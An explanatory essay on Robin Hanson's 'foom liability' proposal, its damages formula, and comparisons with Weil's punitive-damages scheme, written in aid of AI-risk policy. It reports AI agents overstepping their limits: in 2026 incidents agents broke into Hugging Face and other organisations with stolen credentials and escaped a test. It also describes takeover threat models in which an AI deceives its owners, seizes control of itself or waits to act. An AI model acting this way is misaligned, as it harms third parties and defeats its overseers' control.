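# Robin Hanson's "foom liability": making AI owners pay for near misses

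## What did Hanson propose, and what was it a response to?

Foom liability is a proposal to make the owners of artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay heavily for accidents that look like a small version of an AI catastrophe. Owners would owe damages even if they had taken reasonable care. The damages would multiply with each feature the accident shared with "foom", a scenario in which one minor AI system improves itself so fast that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Owners would also have to carry insurance so that they could pay.

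The idea comes from Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability*, a post of about 600 words published on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 20 April 2023. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to the university's page *Robin D. Hanson*, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His post is a sketch, not a draft law. He named no legislature, set no minimum for the insurance, and left two numbers in the damages formula open to debate. Hanson, who did not think that AI would probably kill everyone, called the idea a compromise with people who did.

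### The foom scenario

Hanson describes foom as a chain of assumptions. Someone asks an AI system to improve itself. The system then finds an unusually "lumpy" innovation, meaning one big gain instead of the many small ones that normally make up progress. The innovation must be huge, help across a very wide range of tasks, and keep producing rapid gains while the system's abilities grow by many factors of ten.

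The trick also has to stay secret. A commenter asked why Hanson assumed this, given that some people might want to help an AI along. Hanson answered that if the trick gets out, many projects can use it at once, so no single project ends up far more capable than everyone else put together.

The remaining steps in the scenario concern the AI's behavior and its owners' oversight rather than its ability. The AI somehow stops being a tool and becomes an agent that pursues its own goals over a wide range of actions. Its values, which Hanson defines as whatever best explains its choices, change radically as it grows. Its owners either notice nothing alarming or notice and fail to act, until the AI can hide its plans or seize control of itself and defeat anyone who resists. It keeps growing, then acts on its changed values and kills everybody.

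Some of these links were already less far-fetched in 2023 than the list suggests. The reader who asked about secrecy pointed to Auto-GPT, an open-source project from that spring. Some of its contributors openly hoped to build a self-improving, autonomous AI outside human control. If people are trying to build agents on purpose, the condition that an AI "somehow becomes an agent" is not hard to meet. A secret, enormous, general-purpose innovation is a bigger hurdle, and most of Hanson's scepticism is about that.

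### The pause debate

The post appeared during a public argument about whether to stop AI development. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market.

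Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about foom for years and had debated Hanson on it, thought the letter was too weak to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted a complete, indefinite, worldwide shutdown. He argued that people normally learn to control a technology by failing and trying again, but that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to try again.

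Hanson rejected both demands in an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, on 14 April. He thought much of the alarm came from "othering", the habit of uniting against whoever seems dangerously different. His view has not softened; a September 2026 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, is titled "Don't Other AIs". He described the petition as demanding a moratorium on AI research progress. The institute had asked for something narrower, but most of his objections would apply to that too.

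### Why Hanson opposed a pause

Hanson's main objection to foom is that it needs too many unlikely things at once. He put the overall chance at much less than one percent in his Quillette essay, the later part of which is excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *What are reasonable AI fears*. He wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, and that a technology with all three properties is rarer still. He saw no strong reason to expect capable AIs to turn into agents, or their values to change radically as they grow. He also found it hard to believe that owners who test and monitor a very profitable system would miss such a change.

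Hanson did not publish a probability for each step, but seven independent assumptions at even odds would have a 1 in 128 chance of all being true, a little under one percent. That figure depends on the assumptions being independent. A reader on the forum objected that an AI able to improve itself would, for that very reason, tend to make fast and lumpy progress, so two of the assumptions would tend to be true together. The more the assumptions are linked in this way, the less their number lowers the overall probability.

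Hanson also argued from economic history. In early March, before the open letter, he wrote on his blog that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation. Even with these innovations, which he considered the three biggest in history, large parts of the world grew together, and no small part suddenly exterminated the rest. He expected AI to transform the economy over roughly a decade, at some point in the next few centuries, after which output might double every few months instead of about every fifteen years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch a problem. He expected AI failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which would hurt the venture concerned but leave everyone else able to survive.

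A critic replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that nobody could be 90 percent sure the pace would be survivable when the size of each step towards superhuman AI was unknown. Hanson answered that the critic called historical trends an arbitrary basis for an estimate but offered only uncertainty instead. Hanson's criticism is fair, but it does not show that AI belongs in the same class as ploughs and steam engines, which was their real disagreement.

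Even someone who gave foom a higher probability might doubt that a pause would help. A year earlier, Hanson (2022) had argued in *Foom update* that efforts to control a thing usually depend on its details, which is why people have mostly waited for concrete examples. In the year 1000, nobody could have done useful work on how to control cars or international courts. Hanson thought that, for now, people should save their resources or spend them on better control of existing organisations. He and Yudkowsky disagree most on this point, because waiting for concrete problems is sensible if people survive the first serious one, and Yudkowsky's central argument was that they might not.

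Some people worried about AI argue that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies a long delay. Hanson replied that this assumes the same progress would simply arrive later, whereas he thought progress was fragile and easy to stop. His example was nuclear power, where he says regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept most of the technology's potential from being realised for seventy years. The Future of Life Institute had a precedent that points the other way. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, agreed on rules at Asilomar in 1975, and then resumed their work, and the field flourished. Neither analogy settles how a pause on AI would have turned out. No moratorium had followed by November 2023, as Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) reported.

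### A policy for people who disagree about the risk

Liability was one of the few areas where the two camps already overlapped. The open letter listed "liability for AI-caused harm" among the measures governments should adopt. In his Quillette essay, Hanson wrote that where AI failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, lawmakers should plausibly extend liability law to cover such failures, and perhaps require those involved to hold enough liability insurance. He was discussing ordinary misbehaviour in a world of many competing AI suppliers. He turned to foom later in the essay and mostly dismissed it.

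Six days later he applied the same tool to foom itself. The blogger Peter McCluskey, who wrote about the idea that June in a post also titled *Foom Liability* (2023), read it as partly a response to the calls for a pause. Hanson had also polled his 77,000 Twitter followers on what worried them most about AI, and most of those who answered chose foom.

Hanson puts the risk of foom at much less than one percent, but he says he designed a policy against it because he does not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He prefers what he calls robust policies, which promote total welfare across a wide range of assumptions. He wanted one that would bring large benefits if the risk is high and impose small costs if it is low.

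A pause fails that test because it burdens everyone whether or not the danger is real. Foom liability is supposed to pass because owners owe the extra damages only after a near miss, in which an AI has hurt someone in a way that shares features with foom but falls far short of extinction. Hanson expects many near misses for every full-blown foom, and he expects that owners working to avoid near misses would also be working to avoid foom. He told a commenter that if he is wrong about the danger and near misses hardly ever happen, lawsuits over them will be rare too, and the effect on the industry will be modest.

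The commenter still objected that singling out AI for harsher treatment than other new software takes a side, since the only ground for doing so is that some people think AI is unusually dangerous. He has a point, and it also applies to the two free numbers in the formula. Hanson suggests that once people accept the scheme, they can argue over those numbers, but those who fear foom will want higher numbers than those who don't, so the old disagreement will continue. Arguing over the numbers is probably still better than arguing over whether to shut down an industry. The insurance requirement is harder to reconcile with robustness, because owners must pay premiums before any accident happens, and the premiums will reflect what insurers believe about the risk.

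In *Why I like AI doom liability*, Daniel Filan defends the approach on the same ground as Hanson, that it works whether the risk from AI is high or low. He adds that this holds only if intermediate disasters occur, because if AI goes straight from harmless to lethal, there is never anything to sue over.

### The legal tools

The proposal belongs to tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when they are wrongfully harmed other than by breach of contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who has a related proposal, gave everyday examples in Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024): a car crash, a punch in the face, and a key dragged along someone's car door. Economists like tort law because it deals with externalities, harms to people who took no part in a transaction. The price of an AI product reflects what the buyer and seller care about,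 but not the risk to bystanders unless they can sue the company for compensation.

Hanson combines three existing parts of liability law, each to address a different difficulty. Courts hold drivers to a negligence standard, under which a driver who injures someone owes damages only if he failed to take reasonable care. This works fairly well because judges and juries know what careful driving looks like. They know much less about how careful someone should be with dynamite or a pet tiger, so courts apply strict liability there, and the owner must pay for any harm however careful he was. Nobody knows what reasonable care against foom would be, so Hanson would apply strict liability to AI too.

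The same commenter said that Hanson had the doctrine slightly wrong. Courts impose strict liability on activities they judge inherently dangerous, he wrote, and a rule against activities that are merely unfamiliar would have penalized the first building made with prestressed concrete. Weil's phrase for the test, "abnormally dangerous", supports the commenter. Hanson's reason can still work as a policy argument even if it misdescribes the law. As Weil points out, a liability rule leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work out which precautions make a system safe, so the government does not need to know. This fits Hanson's view that controls depend on details nobody knows yet.

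Strict liability determines when an owner pays, but not how much. Compensatory damages are meant to make good the victim's loss, ideally so fully that the victim would be indifferent between having the accident and the payment and having neither. Punitive damages are added to punish or to deter further. Hanson wants them for deterrence, because some harms never lead to a penalty. If only one victim in four ever collects, a company that owes only compensation expects to pay for a quarter of the harm it does, and fourfold damages would restore the full incentive. Extinction is the limiting case, since no victim survives to collect. Weil makes the same point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* about uninsurable risk, the risk of harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or after which nobody could sue. A company that compensates only for the smaller accident does not pay for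 that risk.

Multiplied damages add no deterrence if the defendant cannot pay them. A company with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, whether it does $60 million of harm or $60 billion, so the threat of larger damages doesn't make it more careful. Hanson therefore includes an insurance requirement, under which anyone at substantial risk of liability would have to prove beforehand that they could pay if they lost in court.

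Hanson is vague about who "anyone" is. He writes of AI "owners", and once of "owners/builders", while McCluskey writes of AI labs and Weil of the companies that train and deploy a system, and these may be different parties. Filan asked Weil about a case in which one company builds a large model, a second adapts it to a task and a third sells the result. Weil answered that the victim could potentially sue all of them. Hanson's post does not discuss such a case. The features he counts towards damages mostly suggest that he means whoever runs the system, since they include negligent monitoring by the owner and an AI that fights its owner for control. A lab that built a model and gave it away a year before the accident may not own the copy that did the damage.

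## How would the damages be calculated?

Hanson gives a single formula for the bill in *Foom Liability*:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages the owner owes, and H is the harm to the victims, in money. N is how many of eight foom-like conditions contributed to causing the harm. Hanson leaves the other two numbers open. M is a fixed sum, greater than zero, that a court adds to the harm. F is a multiplier, greater than one, that the court applies once for every condition it finds. The eight conditions are:

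- the AI was improving itself
- it was an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived someone intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Suppose M is $1 million and an AI does $10 million of harm (H), so M + H is $11 million. The damages then depend on N and F as follows.

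| Conditions found (N) | F = 1.2 | F = 2 | F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 million | $22 million | $33 million |
| 4 | $23 million | $176 million | $891 million |
| 8 | $47 million | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

The harm is the same in every cell. At F = 2, an owner whose case meets all eight conditions owes 128 times as much as an owner whose case meets only one.

The list leaves out secrecy and enormous, lumpy innovation, the parts of the foom scenario that Hanson finds hardest to believe. He may have had little choice, since a court can only count things that turn up in survivable accidents. As a result, though, N mostly measures how badly an AI and its owner behaved. A fairly weak system could meet all eight conditions without coming close to outgrowing the rest of the world.

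### When the formula applies

A reader asked Hanson what kind of near miss a court could act on. He answered that one party must have hurt another in a way it had a duty to avoid, that the harm must have come through an AI, and that at least one of the eight conditions must have been present.

The formula gives D = M when H and N are both zero, but under Hanson's trigger nobody owes anything until an AI has hurt somebody. This answers another reader's objection that M could only be zero, because a positive M would leave everyone owing money all the time, before they had done anything. A reader of McCluskey's *Foom Liability* made a similar mistake, thinking the proposal would create liability for risks that had harmed no one, and dropped most of the objection after seeing that the proposal only adds to the liability for actual harms.

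The word "duty" is more awkward, because it suggests the duty of care in a negligence case, and Hanson wants strict liability. He was most likely separating harms the law protects people from, such as injury and theft, from harms it allows, such as losing customers to a cheaper rival. An AI that undercuts a shop's prices hurts the shopkeeper, but the AI's owner had no duty to avoid that. If this is what he meant, the trigger is compatible with strict liability.

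The condition about negligent monitoring is harder to reconcile with strict liability. Hanson wanted to spare courts from judging how much care is enough, but deciding whether an owner monitored an AI negligently requires a very similar judgment. The owner would have to pay regardless of care, but at F = 2 negligent monitoring would double the damages. One commenter suggested halving the damages for an owner whose system had passed an independent safety audit.

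### Small harms and the fixed sum

M matters most when the harm is small. Suppose an AI lies to its owner, seizes control of its own servers and does only $1,000 of damage before someone stops it. If all eight conditions were met and F were 2, multiplying the harm alone would give a bill of $256,000. Adding an M of $1 million to the harm before multiplying would raise the bill to about $256 million.

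McCluskey imagines a more dramatic case, in which an AI hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, then is shut down without any clear harm to innocent people. He guesses that the right penalty would be around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. He did not derive this figure from Hanson's formula, but a court that found all eight conditions and almost no harm would reach it with M at $1 million and F at about 3.2, or with M at about $39 million and F at 2. Triggering liability would still require a victim, and the people the AI blackmailed would presumably qualify.

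Unfortunately, the same M applies to trivial accidents. If a general-purpose AI agent books the wrong flight and costs a customer $300, meeting just one condition would make its owner liable for just over $2 million. Daniel Filan has suggested limiting such suits to fairly large disasters, to discourage frivolous suits. That limit would protect the owner of the booking agent, but it would also exempt the owner of an AI that did $1,000 of damage while seizing its own servers, which is the kind of case M is most useful for.

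Hanson also doesn't say whether a court adds M once per accident or once per lawsuit. Suppose an accident that meets one condition costs a thousand people $10,000 each, or $10 million in total, and F = 2. If they sue together, the owner owes $22 million. If they sue separately and the court adds M each time, the owner owes about $2 billion.

In June 2024, Hanson added a line saying that "not much more than D" should go to the people harmed, and the rest to "a much more diffuse recipient". He probably meant H, since D is the whole bill and paying it to the victims would leave nothing for anyone else. In the example with four conditions, the victims would receive a little over $10 million, and most of the other $166 million would go to some wider group, perhaps the public. Splitting the money this way removes the temptation to get hurt on purpose and gives victims little reason to pay lawyers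 to prove a fifth or sixth condition. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses a similar arrangement, in which legislation would divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

### Counting the conditions

Because each condition multiplies the damages, the total depends heavily on whether the harm counts as one event or several. A commenter on Hanson's post imagined an AI agent buying up property during market chaos in Los Angeles while contaminated water drives residents out of Seattle. The victims would call this one event, so that all the conditions count together, and the owner would call it two. If F = 2, the owner would owe $704 million for a single event with $10 million of harm and six conditions. If the owner persuaded the court that there were two events, each with half the harm and three of the conditions,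 the total would be $96 million.

The commenter also worried that agents would learn to spread their violations among themselves. Dividing work between agents is already routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how many of the company's researchers run four or more agents at once, including agents started by other agents. A court could close much of the loophole by counting together everything one owner's systems did in the same incident, although lawyers would then dispute what counts as the same incident.

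Another problem is that several conditions are matters of degree. Weil asked Filan how a court would treat a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving", and was not persuaded that all the conditions deserve equal weight. An AI that steals $50 of computing time adds as much to N as one that fights its owner for control.

It is already debatable whether some AI systems meet the self-improvement condition. In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction while people set the priorities. In November it published a study of what its coding agents show about recursive self-improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks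 for running models. A model that writes some of its successor's code is arguably improving itself, but that could also be considered ordinary coding work. A legislature could let conditions count fractionally, so that a score of 0.3 for self-improvement would multiply the damages by 1.23 instead of 2, but someone would still have to decide the score.

Ordinary AI agents may now meet two or three of the conditions before anything goes wrong, since they act on their own, handle a wide range of tasks and help with AI research. This is an inference from how people use these systems in 2026, and neither Hanson nor Weil makes it. If it is right, an unremarkable $10 million accident would cost $44 million or $88 million at F = 2. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, describes a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models broke into another company's platform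 during an evaluation. Lawyers could argue over whether that incident met several of the conditions.

Lowering F would help with ordinary accidents, but it would also weaken the penalty for the worst near misses. If F were about 1.22, meeting two conditions would multiply the bill by 1.5, but meeting all eight would multiply it by only about five.

A better remedy is to use the wording of Hanson's post, which counts a condition only if it "contributed to causing harm". His later reply to the reader only requires the condition to be "present". If an agent that can also write software books the wrong flight, its ability to write software didn't contribute to the harm. The stricter test would keep N low in many everyday cases, but not all. One commenter pointed out that a self-driving car that runs someone over while its owner is trying to steer the other way has, in a sense, fought its owner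 for control.

### Choosing M and F

People who disagree about the risk of foom would also disagree about what M and F should be. One supporter of the idea wrote that anyone who thinks foom unlikely can set F close to 1 and M to a small number. The owner would then owe roughly H, which is ordinary compensation.

In effect, this makes F an estimate of the risk of extinction. Suppose the right penalty for a near miss is the harm done plus the expected cost of the extinction the same conduct might have caused. According to Filan, American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so eight billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion. For the accident in the table that meets all eight conditions, someone who thinks such conduct had a one in a thousand chance of ending in extinction would want F to be about 7.2, while someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would want about 1.3.

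Those two numbers correspond to bills of $80 trillion and $90 million, even though they look close enough to negotiate over. Negotiators could settle on a number in between without agreeing on the probability of extinction, which may be enough for Hanson. But they would find it hard to defend their number without saying something about that probability.

### Weil's alternative

Weil puts the risk estimate into the formula openly, so that companies can expect to pay for the uninsurable risk they create as well as for ordinary harm. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, which come on top of compensation:

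S = U × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

U is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, with each possible catastrophe weighted by its probability. (Weil calls this N, but it is unrelated to Hanson's count N.) C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct, so C_P / C_T is the plaintiff's share. E_P is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. E_A is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

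Weil's example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill and sue. If training and deploying the system carried a one in a million chance of human extinction, and each life is valued at $10 million, U is $80 billion. If the compensable harm totals $100 million, a plaintiff who lost $10 million suffered a tenth of it, so with an average elasticity the punitive damages for that plaintiff are $8 billion. If preventing this injury would have reduced the extinction risk only half as much as preventing the average one, they are $4 billion.

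With M at $1 million and F at 2, Hanson's formula would set damages in the same plaintiff's case at $44 million if the court counted only agency and deception, or $176 million if it also counted wide scope and negligent monitoring. If the chance of extinction were one in 100 million instead, Weil's $8 billion would fall to $80 million and Hanson's figures would stay the same.

The two formulas also reward different precautions. If a company halved its ordinary accidents without making extinction any less likely, Hanson's damages would fall by about half. Under Weil's formula, U would still be $80 billion, so the share of U charged to each remaining dollar of harm would double. In a reply to a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil called for the formula to give heavy weight to elasticity, out of concern that companies might otherwise eliminate the warning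 shots and do little about the catastrophe. A company that eliminated every compensable harm would still escape liability, because there would be no plaintiff.

U is hard to estimate. Weil suggests that testers estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would take it if capable. If those chances were 1% and one in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe by that route would be one in a million. Multiplying each route's probability by the harm it would cause and adding up the results gives a minimum for U, since the testers will have missed some routes. Weil would also have them look for deception, broad abilities, resistance to being shut down and a capacity for self-modification. These overlap a good deal with Hanson's eight conditions, but Weil uses them as evidence about a probability, while Hanson uses his conditions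 to raise an exponent.

The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company trained or deployed the system. Weil says in his post that testers should not raise their estimates because an accident later happened, but in the interview with Filan he allowed that the way a system failed can reveal what its makers should have known. The post has no comparable procedure for the elasticities, which may be harder to estimate.

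### Fixed rules and juries

Weil had talked to Hanson about the formula, and told Filan that Hanson wanted it to limit the discretion of judges and juries. There is a good case for that, because a fixed rule lets owners and insurers estimate a bill before an accident happens and gives a jury less room to punish a company for being rich or unpopular. Weil accepts that discretion brings noise and possible bias, but thinks Hanson's formula would limit discretion less than it seems to, since juries would still have to decide which conditions were met. The exponent also looked arbitrary to Weil, who would rather have a jury roughly estimate the right quantity than precisely calculate one only loosely related to it.

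In Weil's version, experts for each side would testify about how badly things could have gone, and the jury would choose a number. Weil isn't very worried about mistakes. As long as juries don't consistently choose numbers that are too high or too low, companies will still expect to pay, on average, for the risks they take.

That defence works less well for Hanson's formula, because jury errors that average out in the count still raise the average damages. Suppose the correct count in the $10 million accident is four, and a jury is equally likely to find three or five. At F = 2 the damages would be either $88 million or $352 million, an average of $220 million, when the correct amount is $176 million.

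Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that it is enough for damage estimates to be right on average, even under Weil's scheme. He expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. That would give companies a very noisy signal about what to fix, and they might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. This seems right for companies that face only one or two enormous lawsuits, too few for the errors to average out.

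As a compromise, Filan proposed spending a year designing a simple formula in Hanson's style that approximates Weil's. Each condition might have its own multiplier. If testing showed that systems that fight their owners are ten times as dangerous as systems that don't, that condition would multiply the damages by ten, while petty theft might add a few percent. Filan wondered whether judges would resent such a rule, as he thought they resented mandatory minimum sentences. Weil thought minimum sentences were cruder than anything that would work for AI, and he liked the idea of a formula with inputs a jury could easily estimate. He said judges were unlikely to force juries to follow a formula somebody had made up, but a legislature could write one into a statute. In 2024, Weil did not think anyone yet had the technical knowledge to design it.

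## Would penalties for near misses prevent the worst case?

The case for foom liability is a chain of four claims:

1. Nobody can sue after extinction, so any penalty has to come earlier.
2. Foom needs many things to go wrong together.
3. Accidents in which only some of those things go wrong should therefore be far more common.
4. Precautions against such accidents also make foom less likely.

The claim about extinction is hard to dispute. Hanson argues in *Foom Liability* that partial failures should be common, and describes how foom might stop partway. An AI might try to hide its plans and get caught, or try to take control of itself and fail. It might also succeed at both but lack the range of abilities needed to threaten humanity.

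How common near misses are depends on how likely each part of foom is. Suppose foom requires seven independent failures. If each has even odds, there are 126 cases in which only some occur for every case in which all seven do. If each has a one in ten chance, the ratio is about five million to one. So near misses are most plentiful, relative to foom, when foom is very unlikely. This is a problem for Hanson's policy, which he wanted to work whatever the risk. The ratio also falls if the failures tend to occur together, as they might if one very capable AI causes all of them.

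Some precautions against near misses would plausibly also help prevent the worst case. A defender of the proposal on the forum LessWrong gave the example of a company that lets its AI send emails unmonitored, which makes it easier for the AI to run targeted email scams and to engineer a pandemic. If the company starts monitoring the emails to avoid paying for scams, it also somewhat reduces the risk of a pandemic.

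### Harms, not risks

The defender gave the email example in reply to the reader of McCluskey's post who thought that Hanson wanted liability for risks as well as harms. The reader hadn't seen anyone describe a specific harm, short of extinction, that a court could act on. After the email example, the reader asked for a case from any other field in which a near miss that injured nobody had led to liability. The only parallels the reader could think of were regulatory fines, as with tobacco and pollution. The defender answered that Hanson's proposal doesn't cover such near misses, because somebody must be hurt.

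That answered the objection, but it also means the proposal covers fewer near misses than it first seems to, because the incidents closest to foom don't always harm anyone. If an AI tries to escape from its owner's servers and an engineer shuts it down a minute before it succeeds, nobody is hurt and the owner pays nothing. A clumsier AI that steals from a few strangers while escaping could cost its owner millions.

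One commenter on Hanson's post doubted that many AI failures would fall between harmless and catastrophic. He expected people either to stop a dangerous AI before it hurt anyone or to face something like a bioweapon that kills half the population, which would bankrupt any company. Either way, a court would not award damages that a company could pay.

Events in 2026 suggest that there is a middle. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, the break-in involved stolen credentials and was meant to get information needed to finish a task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, adds that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, that Anthropic agents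 sent a false tip to a real police department, and that Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

The Hugging Face break-in arguably met at least three of the eight conditions, since it involved an agent, a wide scope of tasks and theft. It affected an outside company without ruining anyone. But we can't calculate a rate from these incidents, because for each known hack there may have been many others that hurt nobody or that nobody noticed.

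Even a real victim may not sue. Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A public interest law group did sue in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), but OpenAI considers the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

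Hanson's formula might not have made much difference here. With three conditions met, M at $1 million, F at 2 and little measurable loss, OpenAI would have owed about $8 million. That is far less than Delangue asked for, and too little to worry a company of OpenAI's size.

### How far the penalties fall short

Suppose a near miss costs a company $10 billion, which Weil told Filan is about the most that insurance policies currently cover. The $80 quadrillion value of all human lives is 8 million times as much. The company's expected penalty therefore matches the expected loss from extinction only if a penalised near miss is at least 8 million times as likely as extinction.

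If a project had a one in a billion chance of causing extinction, the expected loss would be $80 million. A 0.8 percent chance of a $10 billion penalty would match that, which seems possible. But if the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected loss would be $80 billion, and the company would have to expect eight such penalties to match that. Counting people who would otherwise have been born later would make the expected loss even larger.

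McCluskey accepts that liability can't provide the ideal incentive, and in his own *Foom Liability* he guesses that it would provide about a tenth of that incentive. This looks optimistic, because with $10 billion penalties, providing even a tenth would require 800,000 near misses for every extinction.

He doesn't need the guess to be right, however. If a company has a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion penalty, it should be willing to pay up to $50 million for a precaution that halves that chance. If the precaution also halves the chance of extinction, everyone else benefits, even if the company never thought about extinction.

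This is McCluskey's main reason for supporting the idea. He isn't very worried that Google DeepMind will train a system that it believes has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, presumably because the people who work there would die too. He worries more about a less responsible lab, whose insurer sees a 5 percent chance of a minor war where McCluskey sees a 5 percent chance of extinction. Such a lab is overconfident about safety but still rational enough to respond to the expected bill for a medium-sized accident. If the war would cost it $10 billion, the expected bill is $500 million, which gives the lab a good reason to slow down even if it is completely wrong about extinction.

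One of Hanson's commenters had made a similar point as a criticism. If an AI builder agrees that an accident is strong evidence that AI will kill everyone, he will stop without being sued, so penalties only matter when people dispute what an accident shows. The commenter preferred a kind of policy bet, in which the two camps agree now on events that would trigger tighter restrictions. People who think the risk is low could accept this because they expect the events never to happen. But the builders who would dispute what an accident shows are the overconfident ones McCluskey worries about, so he can accept the criticism and keep his conclusion.

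His argument is weaker for small risks, where fear of dying doesn't restrain anyone much. In the interview with Filan, Weil gives the example of a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. The company expects to make $50 billion, and its executives would hardly notice the added danger to themselves, but the expected loss of life is valued at $80 billion. Even a certain $10 billion penalty would leave the company $40 billion ahead. A penalty that is only a fraction of the ideal one therefore wouldn't change the company's decision, even if it judged the risk accurately.

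### A dangerous AI might wait

Some people who fear foom don't expect near misses at all, and a commenter on Hanson's post explained why. An AI clever enough to foom would realise that it could, and that its chances would improve if it waited a little longer. Its abilities would be growing so fast that its chance of success might soon rise from 50 percent to 99.99 percent. If AIs were likely to try and fail, people could make them fairly safe by adding more barriers and kill switches, and foom would not be so frightening. The commenter didn't find this view convincing, but he predicted that people who held it would see no use in Hanson's proposal.

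Yudkowsky did see some use in foom liability. "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping," he wrote, and Hanson added the remark to his post. Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition, and the remark doesn't commit Yudkowsky to Hanson's reasoning. He may have thought near misses were possible. He may also have thought that the threat of enormous damages would slow AI development everywhere, which is closer to the shutdown he had called for three weeks earlier.

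An AI might act early for a couple of reasons. Its developers may keep training it, and further training could change its goals, so an AI that waits may lose the goals it was waiting to pursue. Weil draws here on the work of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AIs that scheme against their makers. An AI may also not mind getting caught. The one in Weil's drug-trial example might care only about the trial's results, which it would have by the time anyone discovered the coercion.

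The drug-trial AI isn't much like foom, because an AI with such narrow goals has no reason to take over the world. Penalising its owner does little to protect against a patient AI with broader goals. Weil answers that a company usually can't be confident which kind it has built. Even if a particular system would never have a near miss, a slightly different version might, so the company still has a reason to be careful.

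Weil also points out that the penalties can work even if no accident happens. If a company expects that its system would probably cause a costly near miss before it caused a catastrophe, it will take care to avoid both, and may never have to pay. But this depends on what the company's executives expect. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded that his framework wouldn't work very well if they expected warning shots to be rare. McCluskey has the same problem, because an executive who is sure that his AI is safe may not expect the medium-sized accident either.

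If near misses are rare, foom liability would cost little, as Hanson points out, but it might also have no benefit. That doesn't matter if they are rare because AI is safe. If they are rare because dangerous AIs wait, the policy will be useless in the situation it was designed for. Nobody could tell which was true by counting lawsuits, and a policy that had worked perfectly would produce the same low count.

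### Fewer accidents, same danger

A company might also prevent most of its near misses without making foom much less likely. Suppose it expects to pay $100 million for near misses and can afford only one precaution. A filter on outgoing payments and messages would prevent 90 percent of the near misses but reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 percent. A better training method would halve both the near misses and the risk. The company would buy the filter because it saves $90 million, compared with $50 million for the training method.

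The elasticities in Weil's formula are meant to prevent this. Hanson's formula has nothing comparable, although the damages fall if a precaution removes one of the eight conditions. A training method that made the AI less deceptive might then look better than the filter, but only for accidents the filter would have missed.

Suppressing near misses also means people learn less from them. One reader told Weil that he wanted a policy that discouraged all bad outcomes without discouraging small, early warnings. A penalty on near misses seems unlikely to do that, because near misses are such warnings. They would also be the concrete examples that Hanson wants people to wait for.

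### Hiding the evidence

A company can try to hide a near miss. A commenter asked what a company would do if it caught its AI trying to escape its safety controls and hack NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, to kill everyone. He thought liability would strongly encourage the company to tell no one. The reply was that companies will want to prevent even the near misses that nobody would detect, because the same efforts prevent those that would be detected.

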